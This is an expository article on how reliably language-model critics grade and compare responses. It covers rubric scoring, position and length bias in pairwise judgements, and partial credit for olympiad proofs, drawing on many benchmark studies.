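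One question asked for the Iraqi nicknames of the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, which come from their red and green colours. The rubric had 37 points for correct content. Muse Spark earned none and lost 26 for errors, such as using the nickname for 250 dinars, so its score was −26/37, or −70%. If a grading model had missed only the six-point penalty for the 250-dinar nickname, the score it gave would have differed from the human one by 16 percentage points, which is more than the average deviations of 10 to 13 percentage points in this study.

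The penalties in a rubric also helped the grading models a lot, because the models only had to confirm the errors described to them rather than find errors themselves. The human grader added a penalty only after seeing that error in the answer, so a model that always answered "error present" would have agreed with the human on every penalty.

This design also pushes the measured bias towards leniency. The rubric contains no penalties for errors that the human thought were absent, so whenever a model disagrees about a penalty, it gives a higher score than the human did. Abdoli and colleagues found that four of the five models were too generous on average, by 2.0 to 6.6 points, while GPT-5.4 was 1.1 points too strict. The rubric may explain some of that generosity.

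The main difficulty is that the study grouped answers by the model that wrote them and not by their own quality. Muse Spark has the middle average, but its answers to the four kinds of question had average scores far from the middle:

| Answering model | All answers | Iraqi, cultural | Iraqi, linguistic | Egyptian, cultural | Egyptian, linguistic | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
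| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62 | 17 | 32 | 67 | 95 | 12.00 |
| Muse Spark | 38 | −23 | −23 | 64 | 73 | 10.05 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6 | −9 | −8 | 19 | 8 | 12.77 |

Muse Spark did well on the Egyptian questions and had the worst averages on the Iraqi ones. Its overall score of 38 averages good and very bad results, so its low deviation doesn't show that mediocre answers are easiest to grade. Clearly good and clearly bad answers could just as well be easiest, which would agree with Zeng and colleagues' explanation. Some of the gap between the dialects may also come from the human graders, because the Egyptian graders were more lenient and only one person graded each answer.

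Differences in the grading panels don't explain the result. All five models graded Muse Spark, while four graded each of the other two. If each grading model deviated by its usual average, we would expect about 11.8 points for Gemini, 11.5 for Muse Spark and 11.1 for Grok. The actual differences are larger and in a different order.

Abdoli and colleagues suggest that Muse Spark was easy to grade because it made explicit errors, often by inventing details or misattributing expressions. They think graders undervalued some of Gemini's more nuanced correct answers. Their account of Grok is less consistent. They say in one place that its weak answers tempted graders to give too much credit for superficially correct elements, and in another that it often left out the right term, which gave graders little to disagree about. The second explanation would make Grok's answers easy to grade, but they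 had the highest deviation.

These explanations are about the style and kind of error, so they might apply only to three particular models. Sorting the 302 answers by their human scores and comparing the deviations within each dialect could give a better answer.

### How much does quality matter?

The best-supported result is that the stronger critics in CriticEval wrote worse comments on high-quality responses than on low-quality ones. This holds for every one of those critics in both parts of the test. The other patterns either reverse between the two parts or could plausibly result from how the researchers grouped or scored the responses.

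Critique quality differs more between subjects than between response quality levels. The 17 stronger critics lost about 0.85 points between the low and high levels. Across all critics in CriticEval, critiques averaged 4.92 on tasks such as chat and translation but 3.19 on mathematics and programming, a gap of 1.73. In the Arabic study, all five models deviated more from human scores on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 points, while the answers of the three models differed by at most 2.7.

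A critic's result at one quality level is hard to interpret if the mix of subjects differs between levels. A clearer test of current models would use several responses to the same question from the same source model, keep fully correct answers separate, and count how many known errors each critic found.

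## Can critics tell which of two close responses is better?

When a critic compares two answers to the same question, the subject is the same for both, so we can look more directly at how its accuracy depends on the quality gap. The standard description is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have qualities q_A and q_B, the chance that a judge prefers A is

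P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B))

With a gap of 3 points, the judge picks the better response 95% of the time. This falls to 73% with a gap of 1, 62% with a gap of 0.5, 52.5% with a gap of 0.1 and 50% with no gap. The points are on the model's own scale, where each extra point multiplies the odds of a right choice by about 2.7, so they don't correspond to marks out of 7 or 10.

This model can also describe a critic that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The "chance" is then the share of pairs with a given gap that the critic gets right.

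*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, describes data in which annotators recorded which of two responses they preferred and how strongly. Meta used this data to train two reward models, critics that give each response a single number, by minimising −log P, where P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the annotators' choice. The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response the annotators preferred.

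| Annotators' preference | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the safety model's results correspond to gaps of about 2.8, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.2.

Some of this decline comes from the annotators, who also agreed with one another less about similar responses. Suppose the annotators identify the better response in 60% of the closest pairs and a critic identifies it in 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the critic and the annotators agree on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of pairs, which is about what Meta's models scored. Even a perfect critic would score only 60%. So a critic that scores near 50% on close pairs isn't necessarily guessing.

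Newer critics also do better when the gap between two responses is larger. In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) took correct answers to questions about videos and added errors of graded severity. The accuracy of two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and InternVL3.5-8B, rose steadily with the difference between the answers' ratings.

### Choosing correctly in both orders

One CriticEval pair contains a low-quality and a high-quality response to a user who asks whether the new Elder Scrolls game has a release date. One response gives the date of a different Elder Scrolls game. The other says it doesn't have this information and recommends the official website. The label favours the second response, although neither gives the new game's release date.

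In 2024, the critics that Lan and colleagues tested succeeded on an average of 39.73% of low–high pairs and 29.80% of medium–high pairs. A critic succeeds only if it chooses the better response in both presentation orders, so one that guesses independently each time would succeed on 25% of pairs.

A critic that favours one position can also score far below the 25% guessing rate. Six of the 13 models in the main results scored below that rate, and Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama2-7B-Chat each scored only 5.33%. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 57.33%.

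The two-order score doesn't show whether a critic failed by choosing the worse response both times or by changing its choice when the order changed. On the low–high pairs, the critics were right in about 70% of individual judgements if every failure was a changed choice, but in only 40% if they were wrong both times in every failure. For medium–high pairs, the range is 30% to 65%. The lower score on close pairs could therefore mean more wrong choices, more dependence on order, or both. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately would show which.

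The scoring rule also complicates comparisons with reward models. UltraRM-13B, a reward model, scored 54.67% and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 40.67%, and Lan and colleagues conclude that UltraRM-13B was much better at this task. But a reward model scores each response separately, so order can't affect its choice, and it would score 50% by guessing. UltraRM-13B scored 5 percentage points above its guessing rate, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 16 points above its own. Another reward model, Ziya-7B, scored 40%, which is worse than guessing.

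### Why position bias matters most for close pairs

Position bias is a tendency to prefer whichever response appears in a particular place in the prompt. We can add it to the Bradley–Terry model as a bonus, b, for the response that comes first:

P(first over second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_first − q_second + b))

The table uses a bonus of 1. The last two columns assume that the critic's random errors in the two orders are independent.

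| Quality gap | Right when the better response is first | Right when it is second | Right in both orders | Right in both orders without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 20% | 25% |

With a gap of 3, changing the order changes the critic's accuracy by 10 percentage points. With a gap of 0.5, it changes it by 44 points, and the critic usually chooses the worse response if that one comes first. The bonus is the same size in every row, but there is less difference in quality to outweigh it. (In the bottom row, neither response is better, so "right" just means choosing a particular one.)

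Experiments have found that language models judge less consistently when two responses are closer in quality, though the effect is not always strong. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), GPT-4's verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses when their scores were at most one point apart, but were fairly stable when the gap was at least three points. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) compared scientific papers instead of chat responses, and found that verdicts were only weakly more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart.

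Some current critics still often reverse their verdicts when the two answers swap places. Islam and Song found that Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite did so about half the time, while Qwen-3.8-Max and Gemini-3.7-Flash were mostly consistent. A critic that guessed at random each time would also reverse about half of its verdicts, so the reversals alone don't show whether the less consistent models favoured a position or were guessing.

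When a critic's preference changes with the order of the responses, the position it chooses can reveal a bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded these choices in comparisons of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly biased towards the second position. In 908 such cases, it chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer such cases, 142, and a much weaker preference for the second position.

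Other critics favour the first position. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve critics in seven languages and found this preference overall, though it varied with the language and the criterion. Excluding ties, the human annotators also preferred the first response, A, in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. The better models' responses may have appeared first more often, or people may also have a position bias. Either way, a critic that always answered "A" would match most of these labels, so a test should present each pair in both orders.

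Running the same prompt again doesn't reveal position bias, because the responses stay in the same order. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but it was also among the critics with the most position bias.

One remedy is to train critics to be consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes training that rewards a critic for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict when the two responses are swapped. Both rewards are necessary, because a critic could be perfectly consistent by always choosing the longer response.

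Swapping the order of the responses can't correct a preference for length, since the longer response is still longer in either position. Ten of the twelve critics in PRIMEAPE favoured longer responses more often than people did. For the same reason as position bias, this preference should cause the most errors on close pairs.

### When a larger gap gives lower accuracy

The 2025 MM-CRITIC results fit the Bradley–Terry model less neatly. Zeng and colleagues had nine models choose between responses from different score bands. Each pair counted as one choice, so random guessing would score 50%.

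| Critic | Low–medium | Medium–high | Low–high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 84% | 59% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.0% | 71.6% | 93.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.6% | 65.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 58.9% | 74.0% |
| Grok-2-vision | 86.7% | 47.5% | 68.7% |

Every critic did worst on medium–high pairs, as Zeng and colleagues expected, because the differences are subtle. More surprisingly, eight of the nine critics did better on low–medium pairs than on low–high pairs, which should be the easiest because the gap between low and high should equal the other two gaps combined.

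In the Bradley–Terry model, the average accuracies on low–medium and medium–high pairs correspond to quality gaps of 1.65 and 0.38. Their sum, 2.03, predicts 88% accuracy on low–high pairs, but the actual average was 78%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation predicts 93.9%, exactly its published result. The exact match is partly luck, but it shows that the shortfall on low–high pairs isn't inherent in the pairs themselves.

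The sets are small, with 208 low–medium pairs, 76 medium–high pairs and 201 low–high pairs. For a critic with average accuracy, a six-point difference between the low–medium and low–high sets could easily be due to chance. All nine critics judged the same sets, so their agreement doesn't amount to nine independent results. But Grok-2-vision's 18-point difference is about 4.5 times its standard error, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

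The medium–high results are even less certain. With 76 pairs, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a critic that scored 59% could have been guessing. Some scores must also be based on fewer pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.6%, but with 76 pairs, 54 correct choices would give 71.1% and 55 would give 72.4%.

Ordinary noise in GPT-4o's labels can't explain the puzzle, because it should reduce accuracy more on low–medium pairs than on low–high pairs. A small scoring error can easily reverse a low–medium pair whose true scores are 4 and 5, but only a very large error can reverse a low–high pair. A wrong recorded answer could cause an error that large, but this probably didn't happen often, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 94% of the low–high labels.

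The sets also contain different tasks. The low–medium set has 30 programming pairs and 11 from a category called "metric", while the low–high set has 15 and 23. Replacing about 10% of the pairs would give the two sets the same mix. Even if a critic got all of those pairs right in one set and only half in the other, its scores would differ by about 5 points. The mix of tasks may therefore explain much of the average difference, but not Grok-2-vision's result. The mix matters more for the medium–high set, where 30 of the 76 pairs are about perception, only one is about planning, and none are about mathematics.

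The most likely explanation seems to be that questions also differ within the same category. Many low–high pairs probably come from questions with one right answer, where one response is right and the other is wrong but looks just as good. To choose between them, a critic has to solve the problem. In a low–medium pair, both responses may be wrong, but the low one may be visibly worse, for example because it is irrelevant or incomplete.

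The spread of scores fits this explanation. On low–medium pairs, eight of the nine critics scored between 83.5% and 86.7%, as expected if the worse response was usually obvious. On low–high pairs, scores ranged from 68.7% to 93.9%. Grok-2-vision was the best critic on low–medium pairs and the worst on low–high pairs. It may have been good at recognising a poor response but less good at solving the questions. Even GPT-4o agreed with only 74% of its own low–high labels when it judged without the recorded answers.

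One could test this explanation by forming all three kinds of pair from the same questions. Any remaining difference would then have to come from the responses or their labels.

### Close in wording, far apart in quality

Two responses can look almost the same and still differ greatly in quality, like two solutions to the razor problem that end in 25 and 75 cents. This may help explain why, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B matched human preferences almost as often on pairs with similar responses (64.8%) as on English prompts (65.9%).

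Several tests concentrate on differences that a critic could miss if it judged by general impression. Mikhailov and colleagues list their sizes and designs:

| Test | Size | What the critic has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 pairs | which response follows the instruction |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | which response is verifiably correct |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | which response has better content when the style varies |
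| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | which of four responses is best, with some ties |

The razor problem can illustrate all four. For LLMBar, suppose the user asks for only a number. An answer of "25" follows the instruction, while a friendly, fully explained solution doesn't. For JudgeBench, the critic would choose between the 25-cent and 75-cent solutions. *Reliability without Validity* reports a kappa of 0.289 for Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, the third lowest in that study. If the two answers are right equally often and the critic never calls a tie, that kappa corresponds to about 64% accuracy.

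In RM-Bench, the correct answer might be one plain sentence, while the wrong one might have headings and a confident summary. A critic biased toward polished formatting scores the wrong answer higher for its style, much as a critic with position bias scores a response higher for where it appears. Varying the style of both responses shows how large the formatting bias is.

In RewardBench 2, a critic usually has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If the best response is one Bradley–Terry point ahead of three equally good rivals, a critic chooses it with probability e/(e + 3), or 48%, compared with 73% if there is only one rival. The same critic therefore scores lower on this test than on pairs. The ties part tests whether a critic finds a difference where there is none. For example, when "25 cents" and "$0.25" are both right, a critic should score both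 well above "75 cents" and give the two nearly equal scores.

PlaylistEval controls small differences more directly. Gemini-3-Flash wrote four worse versions of each correct answer, adding errors in visual details such as colours and gestures but keeping the length, tone and structure the same. Islam and Song then removed pairs that two weaker models both judged correctly. In most of the remaining 630 pairs, the two answers are one or two rating points apart. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored highest among the models, at 75.4%, while human annotators scored 93.0% on a sample of 152 pairs.

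Much of that gap comes from the difficulty of finding the evidence. The videos in each subject last about 100 hours, and the critics saw only a selection of frames. In 100 pairs that the four strongest critics got wrong, the deciding moment was missing from those frames in about 76% of cases, and the critics misread a visible detail in about 6%. When Qwen-3.7-Flash received material only from the two relevant video segments, its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.6%. The benchmark shows that current critics often choose wrongly when the difference is small and hard to locate, but it doesn't show that they would miss the same difference if someone pointed it out.

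### Ties and separate scores

A critic that can't distinguish two responses may call a tie if the instructions allow it. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) gave models pairs of search results that people had graded for relevance. The models called more ties when the grades were closer, but when they chose a result, even the least accurate model was right more than 85% of the time. They usually failed to identify the better result, but seldom chose the worse one.

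Ties make accuracy and consistency harder to interpret. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called a tie in 13.8% of judgements of overall quality and 72.4% of judgements of truthfulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best critic, matched 68.8% of all labels, but always giving the most common label would match 66.0%.

*mimeo* (2026) also points out that allowing ties changes how often a critic would agree with itself across the two orders by chance. Suppose a critic ignores the responses and answers at random, calling a tie 80% of the time and choosing each position 10% of the time. It would give the same verdict in both orders for 0.8² + 2 × 0.1² = 66% of pairs. That would look better than the 50% expected by chance from a critic that has to choose.

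Scoring each response separately also avoids position bias, but it produces many ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a critic that chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The critic's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Because its scores were coarse, 67% of the pairs tied.

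Direct comparison recovered much of the information lost by scoring responses separately. In Landesberg's test with two responses per prompt, choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over random choice, and direct comparison achieved 61.2%. If random choice gave an average quality of 5 and perfect choice gave 6, these methods would give about 5.2 and 5.6. When responses are close, it is therefore worth asking the critic to compare them directly, in both orders.

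## Can critics award partial credit on an expert marking scale?

Comparing two responses shows which is better, but both may be bad. To judge how good a single response is, a critic has to place it on a scale, and mathematics competitions have an established one. Graders at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7, and an incomplete proof can earn partial credit.

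### How a marking scheme turns a proof into points

A marking scheme divides the seven points among the steps of a solution. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem concerns a polynomial P that has no repeated roots and isn't zero at 0. Every polynomial of a certain lower degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. Students have to prove that P has a non-real root.

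The solution assumes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

1. Show that it is enough to consider a polynomial with k + 1 roots (1 point).
2. Leave out each root in turn. This gives k + 1 polynomials, each with a zero coefficient, but only k − 1 places where the zero can be. Two of them must therefore have a zero in the same place (2 points).
3. Leave out both of the roots that produced those two polynomials, and show that what remains has two zero coefficients in a row (2 points).
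4. Show that this is impossible for a polynomial with distinct real roots (2 points).

The scheme also has deductions, upper limits for certain failures, and a list of things that earn nothing. Here is how it would apply to four invented attempts:

| Attempt | Calculation | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| All four steps, but step 3 never uses the fact that the two roots differ | 7 − 1 for a minor gap | 6 |
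| All four steps, but the proof of step 4 is flawed | at most 1 + 2 + 2 + 1, limited to 5 | 5 |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Tries two examples, names a theorem that is useful for step 4, and announces the conclusion | no credit for examples or for naming theorems | 0 |

An attempt worth 5 can look like one worth 0. Both name the right theorem, fail to prove step 4 and end with the right conclusion, but only the first finds the two zeros in a row. That step takes only a few lines of algebra but requires most of the insight, and a critic that doesn't know the solution can easily miss how much it is worth. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that knowing a different solution isn't enough either, because the critic has to judge how much progress the attempt has made with its own approach.

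Competitions usually keep their marking schemes private, so experts write new ones for *MathArena* (2025), a platform that tests models on new competitions. Ma and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro write schemes from reference solutions, and their experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

### The collections of marked proofs

The largest collection, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), labels proofs only as correct or incorrect. Thirteen people who had taken part in the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it labelled 5,062 proofs by six models. About a tenth of the proofs had two labellers each, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each person errs independently at a rate of p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives an error rate of about 5%.

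*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that human experts marked from 0 to 7. It is part of Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench. Critics see only the problem and the proof, and choose one of four categories: correct (7), almost (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

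Ma and colleagues kept the full scale for their ProofBench dataset, which is separate from Luong and colleagues' IMO-ProofBench. Five experts marked 435 proofs written by three models. More than one expert marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues recommend a critic called ProofGrader, which runs OpenAI's o3 five times and combines the marks.

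The newest of these datasets comes from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems, chose target marks at random, and added errors that should lower each solution's score to its target. Two annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 resulting proofs and were within one point of each other on 85%.

| Source | Proofs | Who marked them | Critics tested | Best result |
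|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 5,062, of which 292 test critics | 13 experts | 13 models | 89.3% accuracy in one run (GPT-5) |
| Luong and colleagues | 1,000 | human experts | 5 models | 54.0% in the right category (o3) |
| Ma and colleagues | 435 | 5 experts | 6 models | average error of 0.93 points (ProofGrader) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 48 | 2 annotators | 14 models | quadratic weighted kappa below 0.70, against 0.76 between annotators |

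GPT-5's accuracy on correct/incorrect labels was about the same as the rate at which the human experts agreed with each other. No critic reached the experts' level of agreement on the finer scales, although the experts also agreed less on those scales, partly because of the noise near cut-offs described earlier.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in other proofs to reach a target mark, revising each proof until the model accepted the result. Experts who checked 50 of these proofs agreed with the target exactly in 67% of cases and within one point in 83%. That is accurate enough for comparing broad quality levels, but not for comparing a 5 with a 6.

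### Which marks do critics get right?

Critics recognise complete proofs more reliably than partial ones. Mahdavi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark two sets of proofs from 0 to 7 without reference solutions. One set had 90 of Gemini's own solutions to difficult problems, and the other came from the 385 solutions by various models that they collected from MathArena. On both sets, Gemini tended to give too many points to proofs that deserved 0 to 4, and its marks were closer to the human marks for proofs that deserved 5 or more.

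*Hyperagents* (2026) found a similar weakness in ProofAutoGrader, an automatic grader designed by Luong and colleagues. The grader recognised 91.67% of correct proofs, but it often marked proofs from the intermediate categories as correct or incorrect. It marked "almost" proofs as correct 98 times and incorrect 27 times. An improved version marked them as correct 70 times and had higher overall accuracy, but it recognised fewer of the correct proofs.

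Critics have more trouble reproducing an expert's score of 0 than a score of 7. When Luong and colleagues tested ProofAutoGrader on 840 proofs, its most common mistake was confusing the incorrect and partial grades. This makes sense because the boundary between them depends on whether an observation counts as progress. In the polynomial problem, for example, noting that none of the roots is zero earns no points, even though it is true and the solution uses it.

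Some of the over-marking at the bottom of the scale would happen even if the critic had no bias toward high marks, because a proof that deserves 0 can't get less than 0. Any error in marking it raises its mark, just as any error in marking a perfect proof lowers it. The average marks in ProofBench range from 1.26 to 3.09, depending on the competition, so a critic that ignored the proofs and gave them all 3.5 would over-mark them by 0.4 to 2.2 points on average.

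Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this explains part of the pattern. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 over-marked proofs worth 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points, but it gave proofs worth 5 to 7 0.8 points less than it did when it had both. Its marks moved towards the middle of the scale instead of all rising. The over-marking of proofs worth 3 or 4 in Mahdavi and colleagues' tests is harder to explain this way, since those marks could easily be too high or too low.

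A critic can also be too generous to its own work. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low. This bias could have affected its results on its own 90 solutions, but it wouldn't explain the same pattern on MathArena, where most of the proofs came from other models.

A critic can identify the key error in a student's solution and still give it too many points. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests critics on students' solutions, describes two such cases. In its examples, critics were lenient when the approach was plausible or the final answer was right, while experts insisted on the steps that the marking scheme required. Such a critic's comments may be more useful than its marks.

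### What changes when the critic sees the solution or the scheme?

Ma and colleagues tested each critic with and without the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows the *mean absolute error*, the average difference in points between the critic's mark and the experts' mark.

| Critic | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
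| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every critic much more than the reference solution did, and it removed most of their leniency. With neither document, all six critics marked too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With the scheme alone, their average marks ranged from 0.4 points too low to 1.0 points too high. Only o3 had a smaller error with both documents than with the scheme alone.

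The scheme may help so much partly because the experts used the same one. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with newly generated schemes for the same problems, o3's marks moved further from the experts'. There is often no single right way to divide seven points. The original scheme shows the critic which division the experts used, so it helps the critic predict their marks as well as understand the proof.

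A reference solution makes little difference when critics label proofs as correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues found that providing one changed GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 89.0% and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. A critic can reject a proof as soon as it finds a serious error, even if it can't repair the proof. But to award 3 points instead of 1, it has to identify what remains to be done.

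Ospanov and colleagues (2026) found similar but smaller gains. Giving critics a reference solution and a marking scheme raised their quadratic weighted kappa by 0.06 on average. Without this material, the best critic reached only 0.53. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with it because they often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

Newer critics also differed in strictness, even with the marking scheme. When Ospanov and colleagues took the most common mark from 16 runs, on average Kimi-K2.5 was 2.15 points too generous, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 1.38 points too generous, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.62 points too strict. In their method, MABGrader, a model argues for each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges those arguments, concentrating on the most promising marks. This reduced Gemini's bias to 0.34 points and raised its kappa from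 0.45 to 0.63, but barely changed DeepSeek's results.

A scheme can also be too rigid if a student finds a different proof. Ma and colleagues compared instructions to follow the scheme literally with instructions to give equal credit for equivalent steps. The flexible version worked better for o3, but the literal version worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A weaker critic may too readily accept an unfamiliar step as equivalent.

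### Why two error measures can disagree

*Exact agreement*, which is the raw agreement between a critic's marks and the experts', treats an error of one point and an error of seven as equally bad, while mean absolute error counts the points. In this invented example, three critics mark five proofs:

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Proof 5 | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
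| Experts | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Critic A | 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Critic B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Critic C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |

Critic A has the best exact agreement, but it gives high marks to two nearly worthless proofs. Critic B never gives the right mark, yet it ranks the proofs correctly and is always within one point. Critic C ignores the proofs and has the same mean absolute error as A.

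A real critic has done worse than C. On the MathArena proofs, the single-call marks that Mahdavi and colleagues collected had a mean absolute error of 2.32 points, while giving every proof the average human mark would have produced an error of 1.87. The critic's marks still had a correlation of 0.665 with the human ones, so it could partly distinguish better proofs from worse ones. Its main problem was that it placed them at the wrong points on the scale.

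The two measures also rank the critics differently on IMO-GradingBench. OpenAI's o3 chose the right category most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO. But Gemini had the lower mean absolute error, 18.4% compared with 20.2%, or about 1.3 points compared with 1.4 if these are percentages of the seven-point scale. The differences are small enough that chance may have affected the order.

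Luong and colleagues convert a critic's categories to points, counting "almost" as 6 and "partial" as 1. Confusing "correct" with "almost" therefore adds very little error, while confusing "almost" with "partial" adds a lot. Even the right category can produce an error. If the experts gave a proof 4 points, the right category is "almost", which is off by 2 points. A critic that always chose the right category would still have a mean absolute error of 3.9%.

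Reducing the marks to pass or fail can hide differences between critics. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and counted a mark of 6 or more as a pass. Each critic had a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human verdict on 85.5% of proofs and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 87.5%, while failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement. But Opus ranked the proofs better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.715 against 0.623. Both critics could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, which limited how well they could rank proofs with marks in between.

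Averaging over many proofs can make a critic look more precise than it is. ProofAutoGrader's average marks for 14 models had a correlation with the human averages of 0.96 on the basic part of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the advanced part. Each average covers 30 problems, so if the errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.37 points. A critic may therefore be accurate enough to rank models but not to mark one student's proof.

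Imprecise marks can still help to choose between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used critics to select one proof per problem. A critic that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect selected proofs with an average human mark of 2.48. ProofGrader's selections averaged 4.14, and the best possible selections would have averaged 4.62. Selecting proofs by ProofGrader's marks also worked better than comparing them directly. Dekoninck and colleagues found the opposite with o4-mini. Its comparisons selected correct proofs about 10 percentage points more often than its marks did. The results probably differ partly because ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

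### Do yes/no criteria remove the difficulty?

A developer can replace a single mark with several yes/no questions. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, does this with criteria written by physicians. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and each criterion the answer meets adds or subtracts up to ten points.

Splitting the mark should prevent some large errors. Suppose a proof deserves 4 of 7 points, each point depends on a separate yes/no question, and a critic answers each question correctly 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will give exactly 4 points about 55% of the time and be within one point about 94% of the time. In a proof, though, the mistakes are often related, because a critic that wrongly accepts an early step may also accept everything that follows from it.

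Yes/no questions can still require difficult judgement. Answering "Does the proof establish step 4?" takes as much mathematics as grading that step on a scale. On *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, human graders agreed on an overall progress grade from 0 to 3 in 56.2% of comparisons. Their agreement on eight yes/no questions varied considerably from one question to another.

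Physicians disagree about yes/no criteria too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tried to trace disagreement to particular physicians or criteria, but 81.8% of the variation remained unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of this variation may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. In law, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that models marking Thai bar-exam essays easily agreed on the mechanical parts of the marking scheme but disagreed on the parts that needed interpretation. In these cases, splitting the grade into separate items concentrated much of the difficulty in certain items, so a developer can at least see which ones need better wording or a human marker.

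A list of criteria can also fail to cover an error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared medical answers with copies that contained inserted errors. If the error didn't change the verdict on any criterion, the two answers tied. For example, an answer about ibuprofen might earn points for giving the maximum dose and advising the patient to take it with food. If someone adds the false claim that ibuprofen is safe to combine with the blood thinner warfarin, and no criterion covers drug interactions, the score stays the same. A critic giving an overall mark could take the false claim into account.

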